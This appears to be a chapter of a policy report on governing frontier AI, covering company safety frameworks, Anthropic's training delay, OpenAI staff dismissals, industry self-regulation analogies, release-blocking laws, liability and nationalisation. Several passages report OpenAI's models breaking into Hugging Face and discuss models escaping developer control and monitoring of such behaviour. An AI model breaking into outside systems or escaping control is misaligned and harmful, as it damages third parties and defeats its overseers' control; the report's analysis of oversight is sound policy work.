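A safety framework is a company's own published policy on which tests and safeguards a model needs before further development or release. The company first sets a capability threshold, which describes an ability that would make a model dangerous. One threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the ability to give people with only basic training real help in making a known biological weapon. Testers then check for the ability, for example by comparing how well novices plan laboratory work with and without the model. If the model has the ability, or the testers can't rule it out, the company must add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers and tighter security around the model's weights. Someone senior then decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

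A company that writes its own safety standard can lower it just before having to meet it. In May 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make biological weapons, so it launched the model with stricter protections that no law required. But eight days earlier, the company had narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protecting the model's weights from theft by sophisticated insiders.

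The three leading American developers' frameworks differ in what they require and who decides.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Regular public reports on risk, and public safety goals | Safeguards before release at the "High" level, and during development at "Critical" | A review of the safeguards once a model reaches a "critical capability level" |
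| Who decides | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by a safety group; the board can overrule them | Internal councils |
| If rivals are less careful | Anthropic may carry on | OpenAI may lower its safeguards | Google may not apply the framework in full |

All three companies have reserved the right to loosen their commitments if their rivals are careless. OpenAI added its exception in 2025, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. Before using it, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and it must stay more protective than the rival. The reasoning, which is partly right, is that safeguards achieve little if an attacker can use another company's model. But if nine in ten attackers would switch to the rival's model, OpenAI's safeguards would still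 stop the tenth. And the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them if the others need to be only slightly more careful.

### Looser rules, and some tighter ones

OpenAI's 2025 rewrite also removed persuasion from the list of dangers that can hold up a release. A danger must now meet five criteria to be listed, including being measurable, severe and new, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet them and that its other safety measures could deal with the problem. The blogger Mowshowitz was unconvinced, and pointed out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the old framework's worst case was a model able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. Google DeepMind had access to much the same evidence but made the opposite decision that September,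 adding a threshold for harmful manipulation and citing its own research on how AI could change people's beliefs in high-stakes situations.

The new OpenAI framework was stricter in one respect, because it covered the danger of using a misaligned model inside the company. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed this but objected that the company hadn't said how sure it must be that its safeguards work. That gap became important in August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its forthcoming model Astra. The announcement was commendably quick, coming the day after OpenAI reached that conclusion. But OpenAI then had to judge for itself which safeguards were enough for a danger that no developer had faced before, and it later released the model.

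Anthropic made the biggest change. Its earlier policies committed it to stop training a model if it couldn't make the model safe enough, but version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that commitment in February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It said that testing had often left it unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. In exchange, it promised regular risk reports, which outside experts would review in some cases.

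*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research group GovAI, judges that it is better for the company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it won't follow. That seems right, but it also means admitting that the original promise was weak. Anthropic made the promise when stopping was a remote possibility and withdrew it once stopping might have been necessary. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, reaching version 3.4 by July 2026.

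### The promises made in Seoul

Frontier developers have also made promises to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four more, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic's decision to carry on if its rivals do is hard to reconcile with that promise.

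METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025. xAI had only a draft by the Paris deadline, then missed its own later deadline and published a final version in August. Publishing a framework is also the easiest part. Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so some of what the researchers wanted was missing from every framework. The standard was demanding for such a young industry, but the researchers were grading only what companies promised, and companies may do less than they promised.

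It is harder to check whether companies do what they have written. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual document describing its safety tests, and published a short version about three weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which Google denied. Nobody could settle the argument because the commitments did not specify what a company had to publish or when.

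Wang and colleagues (2025) found similar gaps when they searched for public evidence that 16 companies had kept promises they made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83%, but the average for protecting model weights was just 17%. Companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security, so outsiders can't tell whether the 17% reflects secrecy or neglect.

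### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced two decisions that headlines tended to merge. Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models because its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay. He said it was mainly meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, and that it might last longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

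Amodei called six weeks very substantial, since the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and began moving more than 100 others. Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic had gone public that month, and its shares rose about 7% after the announcement.

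Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give a median estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though they think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because, in their model of how AI speeds up AI research, other research continues while a training run waits. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the new model would make research 6% faster than the old one does, going without it for 42 days would set progress back by about 2.5 days.

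Anthropic has made a smaller-sounding promise that could matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. If it kept this up while AI took over more of the research, the AI Futures Project expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to every new model, and each lost day means more lost progress as the models get better at research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's work to estimate that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

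Häggström (2026) was scathing about Amodei's plans in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared them to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, but after seeing the 14-day figure, he thought slowing to 85 would have been more accurate.

These estimates measure lost time, however, and Anthropic wanted the six weeks mainly to make its weights harder to steal. If that work prevents one theft, it will have been worth far more than three days. The bigger problem is that outsiders can't check whether the pause changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might have reached a point in its normal cycle when it would be doing other work anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose such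 a deception, which is plausible but depends on employees being willing to speak.

Anthropic also delayed by choice, not under a fixed rule, so it can choose differently next time. Amodei still rejects stopping development. He argues that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top", and describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually took more interest in the practice. This probably works for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy, but it is less likely to make a rival give up a lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic has to stay near the front to have this influence, which pushes its rivals to go faster too.

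Many people in the industry agree that self-regulation isn't enough. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company faces intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to make slowing down possible. Amodei also wants legislation.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

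If outsiders can't see what a developer is doing, its own staff are the main check on it. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It did not say what information was involved.

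The three gave a different account. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' behaviour possible to monitor. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that the way OpenAI talked about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly.

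Both accounts could be largely true. A developer has good reason to guard its secrets, some of which would help an attacker, and the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI applies to everyone. But a rule against sharing sensitive information can stop an investigator from hearing what went wrong, and OpenAI decides what counts as sensitive. Whatever the three researchers did, colleagues who have doubts about a model now have a reason to tell METR less.

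California's law on frontier AI protects some employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to their own managers, but it does not list outside evaluators among the people they can safely tell. OpenAI investigated its own staff and announced the result. An independent body could have looked at the messages and decided who was right.

### Chemical plants and reactors

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves through a shared body, with very different results. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that began in Canada. The main American trade association adopted it in 1988 and required all its members to take part, though they assessed their own progress.

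King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using data on more than 3,000 American plants from 1987 to 1996. They compared each plant's toxic emissions with those of similar plants, so that industry-wide improvement wouldn't make a firm look cleaner. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some tests suggested they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted more than their peers were also more likely to join. King and Lenox concluded that without penalties, such a program can give careless firms a good reputation they haven't earned.

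Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later found that membership raised plants' toxic pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but cut accidents by more than two-thirds. This is probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Self-regulation seems to have worked where the firms themselves bore much of the harm. AI developers also have more reason to protect their customers than to protect other people.

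American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. About every two years, INPO sends experienced engineers to each plant to watch people work and grade the plant. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives at an annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face the other executives. A poor grade can also raise the plant's insurance costs.

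In 1980 a typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By the late 1990s it had less than one. INPO is widely judged a success, but the evidence that it worked is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. Every operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the government tightened its own rules at the same time. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed.

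INPO also needed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to get plant managers to act on its criticism. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO complained for years about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania without getting its managers to change. In 1987 the NRC found operators asleep in the control room and shut the plant down. INPO then sent the owner a damning letter, and the owner's chief executive soon retired. Managers took INPO's criticism much more seriously once they had seen what could happen if they ignored it.

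### Does AI have an INPO?

The nearest equivalent in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes technical guidance, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. This is useful because developers tend to face the same attacks. But the Forum looks much more like Responsible Care than like INPO.

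| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Members assess themselves | Expert teams visit every plant | None |
| Cost of doing badly | Expulsion in theory | Shame before other chief executives, dearer insurance | None |
| Regulator that can halt operations | For some breaches of pollution law | Yes | Not in the United States |
| Who is missing | Firms outside the association | Nobody | xAI and all Chinese developers |

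Anthropic has gone further than the Forum asks. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), it has let METR and two other organisations work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. This is the closest thing in AI to an INPO inspection, but Anthropic volunteered for it and could presumably end it. If the Forum sent the inspectors and required every member to admit them, a developer could not avoid awkward questions by changing evaluators.

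The frameworks also have some legal force, since California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. In May, OpenAI (2026) described how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. The law discourages companies from ignoring their promises, but it doesn't make those promises harder to rewrite, and $1 million is a tiny fine for a company that makes billions of dollars a year.

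AI developers could copy INPO's inspections more easily than the conditions that made them work. In 1979 most American nuclear operators sold electricity in separate areas at regulated prices, so they lost little by telling another company about a mistake. They also expected the public to turn against every reactor if one melted down. AI developers compete for the same customers and engineers, and may gain business from a rival's scandal. A catastrophe could change these incentives by leading to strict rules for all of them, but the nuclear operators founded INPO only after a reactor meltdown.

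## Should governments have the power to block a release?

Managers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant took criticism seriously only after the government shut their reactor down. No American agency has comparable authority over a frontier model. Release-blocking power is the legal authority of a public body or court to stop or reverse a model's release. The European Union has a version of it, and three proposals in Congress would create one in the United States.

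### What the law allows now

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and tell the state how they assess the dangers of using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated changes that removed the ban.

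| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can a regulator stop a release? | No | No | It can restrict or reverse one |

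The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the fine could reach $1.5 billion. But developers don't need permission to release a model, so the Commission would usually act after the release, which is too late if people have already downloaded the weights.

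The EU has also postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI. Most now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices start in August 2028. The high-risk list includes deciding who gets welfare benefits and several kinds of police work, so the postponement gives governments as well as companies more time to comply. The Act does not cover military uses.

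Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out its law will affect how other places govern AI. That is plausible, since the biggest developers are based in California and Congress has not passed its own law.

### A review that companies can decline

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review. Officials measure models' hacking abilities with a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to fall under the review. Developers of those models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using the review as a basis for mandatory licensing and sets no test for biological weapons or loss of control.

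The release of Claude Mythos partly inspired an earlier version of the June executive order. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly dropped that version when technology executives had already arrived for the signing, and that the review period shrank from 90 days to 30. Even so, Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* described the June order as a major change from a more laissez-faire approach. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, complained that the June order still left companies free to release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

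The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews in early August, but an official would not say what was in it (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House had still not published it on September 10 (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). The big developers had seen it, but open-source developers were largely left out. Stan (2026) considers this unfair to newcomers (*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). There is good reason to keep the hacking test secret, since a developer could train a model to do badly on it, but that reason doesn't apply to the rules about who must submit what, and when.

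The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. A Senate bill would require approval before release, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". If that is right, American developers already need a kind of permission, but without the public standard and right of appeal that a statute could give them.

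On September 29 Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The same day, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

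The accord asks each developer to set up four layers of protection (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The company monitors what its models can do and whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor. A committee of independent board members receives their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). If an auditor finds that a company's controls don't work, the company's own board decides what to do.

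The accord has had some effect since then. In October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). It started work on a 120-day timetable and told developers to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

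*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes the accord as a step towards a standard for self-regulation. Even voluntary promises may have legal consequences for companies. After Democrats won the November midterm elections, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised clients to expect more congressional scrutiny and to think carefully before making voluntary commitments.

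### Anthropic's proposal and its leaked bill

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a law modelled on aviation regulation, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can use it. A qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the results showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei writes that the testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

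In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

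The thresholds for damage and casualties mirror California's, but California uses them to decide what developers must assess and disclose. They are much more restrictive as conditions for stopping a release, mainly because of the word "imminent". Suppose a new model has a 1% chance of helping someone make a weapon that does $50 billion of damage within two years, and that $100 million of extra safeguards would remove the danger. The expected harm is $500 million, five times the cost of the safeguards, so Learned Hand's test requires them. But a court might well find that the danger isn't imminent and let the developer release the model without them.

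Requiring a court's approval is easier to defend. The government had just punished Anthropic for its public criticism, so the company had good reason to want a judge to review a hostile official's decision. American competition authorities also generally go to court to stop a merger. But companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days while officials examine it, and the law forbids any merger whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially. An AI law could combine a waiting period with a similar standard, so the government could act on a serious risk before it became an emergency.

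Safety advocates objected just as strongly to the draft's rules on testing. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but they could certify themselves. Developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Even with a fixed fee, a developer may not rehire an evaluator that fails its model.

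An experiment in India suggests that this worry is justified. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, when 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Congress could do the same for AI by charging developers a fee and letting a public body choose the evaluator.

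The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After several days of criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The promise did not cover the objections about evaluators or the threshold for blocking a model.

By December Congress had stronger proposals to consider, and none of them would override stricter state laws.

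| | Who tests the models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Private evaluators, who can certify themselves | Ask a court to block a model that poses an imminent danger |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval that every advanced model would need |
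| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government staff working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of these. Beyer is one of its authors, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Its evaluators would test models before the developer used them internally, which addresses a danger that a check on public release would miss. Most of its provisions would take effect only 18 months after it passed, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

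### What the 737 MAX shows about delegated checks

Aviation is a good model for AI regulation in many ways. American airlines went nearly 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. But the FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how that can fail.

Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software, known as MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor. Boeing made it much more powerful during development but did not properly explain the change to the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know. In October 2018 a faulty reading triggered the software on a Lion Air flight, and the crash killed 189 people. The same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 157.

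A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to the software in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who certified planes on the FAA's behalf knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 survey of these employees, 39% of those who replied said they had seen undue pressure. Boeing also had a strong motive to play down the software, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training.

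After the first crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, dozens of other countries grounded the plane before the United States did. The FAA had the power to ground the plane but used it too late. By the definition used here, leaving the plane in service was arguably reckless.

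An AI regulator could avoid some of this. Outside evaluators are more independent than a manufacturer's employees, though Anthropic's draft would not give them the official appointment that Boeing's certifiers had. A law could require developers to resubmit a model after any large change, since the version an agency approves may not be the one people use. It could also protect evaluators who report bad news directly to the government. None of these rules helps much if the agency has too few engineers to question what it hears. The FAA had about 45 people overseeing some 1,500 at Boeing.

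### Objections to a power to block

Economists usually object that regulators know too little. Amodei cites this objection to explain why Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025. Officials who write rules before they understand a danger may impose pointless paperwork and miss what matters. Developers do know more about their models, but they don't always act on what they know. According to Duball, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its models broke into Hugging Face. Government testers can also find things the developer missed, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Mythos 5. A power to block releases would also give companies a reason to share what they know, because an agency could withhold approval until they did.

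Capture and political favouritism are harder to guard against. The people who understand frontier models mostly work for frontier developers or hope to, and Trump appointed both leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. An administration that tried to drive Anthropic out of military contracting could also find reasons to delay the company's next model. A law can reduce this risk by listing the dangers that justify a block, requiring written reasons and letting a company appeal quickly to a court. Some risk would remain, because officials may need to keep some evidence secret and judges tend to defer to them on national security.

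The 2026 Pew survey found that most Americans distrust both companies and the government on AI, the government somewhat more. They may still want the government to regulate companies, since regulating AI is a different job from building it. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. Hashim and colleagues report that voters in a newer poll for Transformer want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Many Americans seem to want AI rules but don't trust the government to write them, which is an argument for giving the job to a body with some independence from the president.

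Developers' main objection is delay. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and a frontier model is out of date within months. To use invented figures, suppose that a 30-day review costs a developer and its customers $100 million per model. If one model in 100 is dangerous and the review catches half of those, it prevents one disaster for every 200 models. Reviewing those 200 models costs $20 billion, so the reviews are worthwhile only if a disaster would cost more than that. If the agency starts work while the developer is still doing its own tests, and adds only five days, that threshold falls to about $3.3 billion. It would also help to set a deadline after which the developer could go ahead if the agency had not objected.

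A block also restrains only developers within the government's reach. An attacker who can't get an American model may be able to download a Chinese one. This is a reason to use the power mainly on models clearly more dangerous than anything already available.

### Letting regulators compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggest a way to get better information without building a large agency. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they propose that governments set the level of safety they want and let private regulators work out how to achieve it. The government would license these regulators and require every developer to hire one. The regulator would write detailed rules, inspect its clients and penalise those that broke them. Developers could choose between regulators, which would give regulators a reason to find cheaper and less intrusive methods.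 The government would check the results and take away the licence of any regulator whose clients fell below the standard.

Suppose a government required that at most one in 10,000 attempts to get hacking help from a model succeed. One private regulator might require filters, while another might require developers to vet their customers. Officials wouldn't have to know which method was better, because they could hire people to attack the models and count the successes. A private regulator could also pay engineers more than a ministry can.

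The scheme works best where the government can measure results. With engineered pandemics or models that escape control, it can't wait for results, so it would have to judge regulators by their tests and procedures. That would require much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to spare the government from needing. Competition also rewards lenient regulators unless there is a real threat that they will lose their licences. The leaked draft had evaluators compete but didn't license them, so it left out the part of the scheme that is meant to stop them from competing on leniency. Amodei's June proposal, which also allowed for a regulatory market, was better in this respect because the government would authorise and inspect the evaluators.

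### Making developers pay afterwards

Governments could also let developers release what they like and make them pay for any harm that results. In 1984 Shavell gave four considerations for choosing between this approach, known as liability, and safety rules. Liability works better when companies know more about the risk than officials do. It is also cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone has been harmed. Safety rules work better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when victims are unlikely to sue successfully.

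These considerations suggest different remedies for different AI harms. If a model deletes a customer's records, the customer knows whom to blame, the loss is limited and the developer can afford to pay, so the government doesn't need to approve the model in advance. But a company whose model helped cause a pandemic would go bankrupt long before it compensated the victims, and investigators might never trace the outbreak to the model. A check before release does far more to prevent harms like that than the threat of a lawsuit.

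Even for smaller harms, American law is unclear about who pays when a model acts on its own. The plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law and argue that the model's autonomy is no defence (Duball). Anthropic warned prospective investors that it was uncertain which laws would apply to harm done by chatbots. The SAFE AI Act would settle part of this by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That seems fair, since a company that a model breaks into has no contract with the developer and cannot protect itself by choosing a safer product.

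Compulsory insurance could extend liability to bigger accidents. A 1957 law requires the owner of each large American nuclear plant to buy private insurance, and requires all the owners to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident at any plant. Each owner therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors. The insurance and the fund together provide about $16 billion. A similar fund for frontier developers would have far fewer contributors, and insurers have little experience to help them price the risk. The nuclear law also limits what owners have to pay, which gives them less reason to prevent the worst accidents.

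Liability and prior approval can work together, as long as approval doesn't protect the company from lawsuits. American courts generally don't let patients sue over the design of a high-risk medical device that the Food and Drug Administration has fully approved, but patients can often sue over approved drugs. The rule for drugs suits AI better, because a developer that approval protected from lawsuits would gain from hiding a fault until the review was over. But governments shouldn't rely on the threat of losses alone. The 737 MAX cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and the prospect of such losses had not made the company careful enough.

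### Asking a court to stop development

Rather than wait for Congress, Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco on November 12, 2026, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' leaders on the dangers of their own technology (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026).

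Those quotations are useful evidence of recklessness because they show that the executives had considered the possibility that AI could threaten humanity. The plaintiffs still have to show that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair, and the executives can reply that they warned of the danger to reduce it. California law also generally requires private plaintiffs in such cases to have lost money or property, which is a problem for plaintiffs who fear a future harm.

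If the plaintiffs won, a judge would have to decide which training runs count as frontier development, how long to stop them, and what evidence of safety would justify lifting the order. A court has no engineers of its own and hears mainly what the two sides choose to present. It could appoint an expert adviser, but a specialised agency would be much better placed to make these decisions every few months as new models appeared.

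## Should governments own or run frontier AI development?

Public ownership, also called nationalisation, would put the state in charge of what an AI company builds, whereas regulation and lawsuits leave the company's owners in charge. Americans use "nationalisation" for several arrangements, most of which give the government much less control than running a lab would.

| Form | What the government would gain | Who has pursued it in the United States |
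|---|---|---|
| Compulsion | A company's work on the government's terms | Defense Secretary Hegseth, as a threat, in February 2026 |
| Equity stake | A share of the profits, and perhaps votes | President Trump, OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders, in mid-2026 |
| Soft nationalisation | Influence through many partial controls | The Trump administration, though not under that name |
| Single national project | Control of all frontier development | A commission that advises Congress, in 2024 |
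| Public agencies | Labs and datacentres that serve the public | Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in August 2026 |

### Orders, shares and pressure

Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. The Act clearly lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers' for products a company already sells. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that whether it allows more than that depends on what the government demands. If the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the limits in Anthropic's contract, it could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing tasks would be harder to defend, because it looks more like a demand for a new product. Hegseth blacklisted the company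 instead, so no court had to decide whether the Act allowed either demand.

Seizing a company would be harder still. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills without Congress's permission. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests the government might get around these limits by using the Act to claim so many AI chips that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether that would be legal.

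Equity stakes have attracted more interest. The government already holds shares in the chipmaker Intel, and in June Trump said he wanted AI companies to give the public a share. OpenAI then proposed handing over a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion (Techdirt, *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize*, 2026). According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that the other leading developers do the same. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

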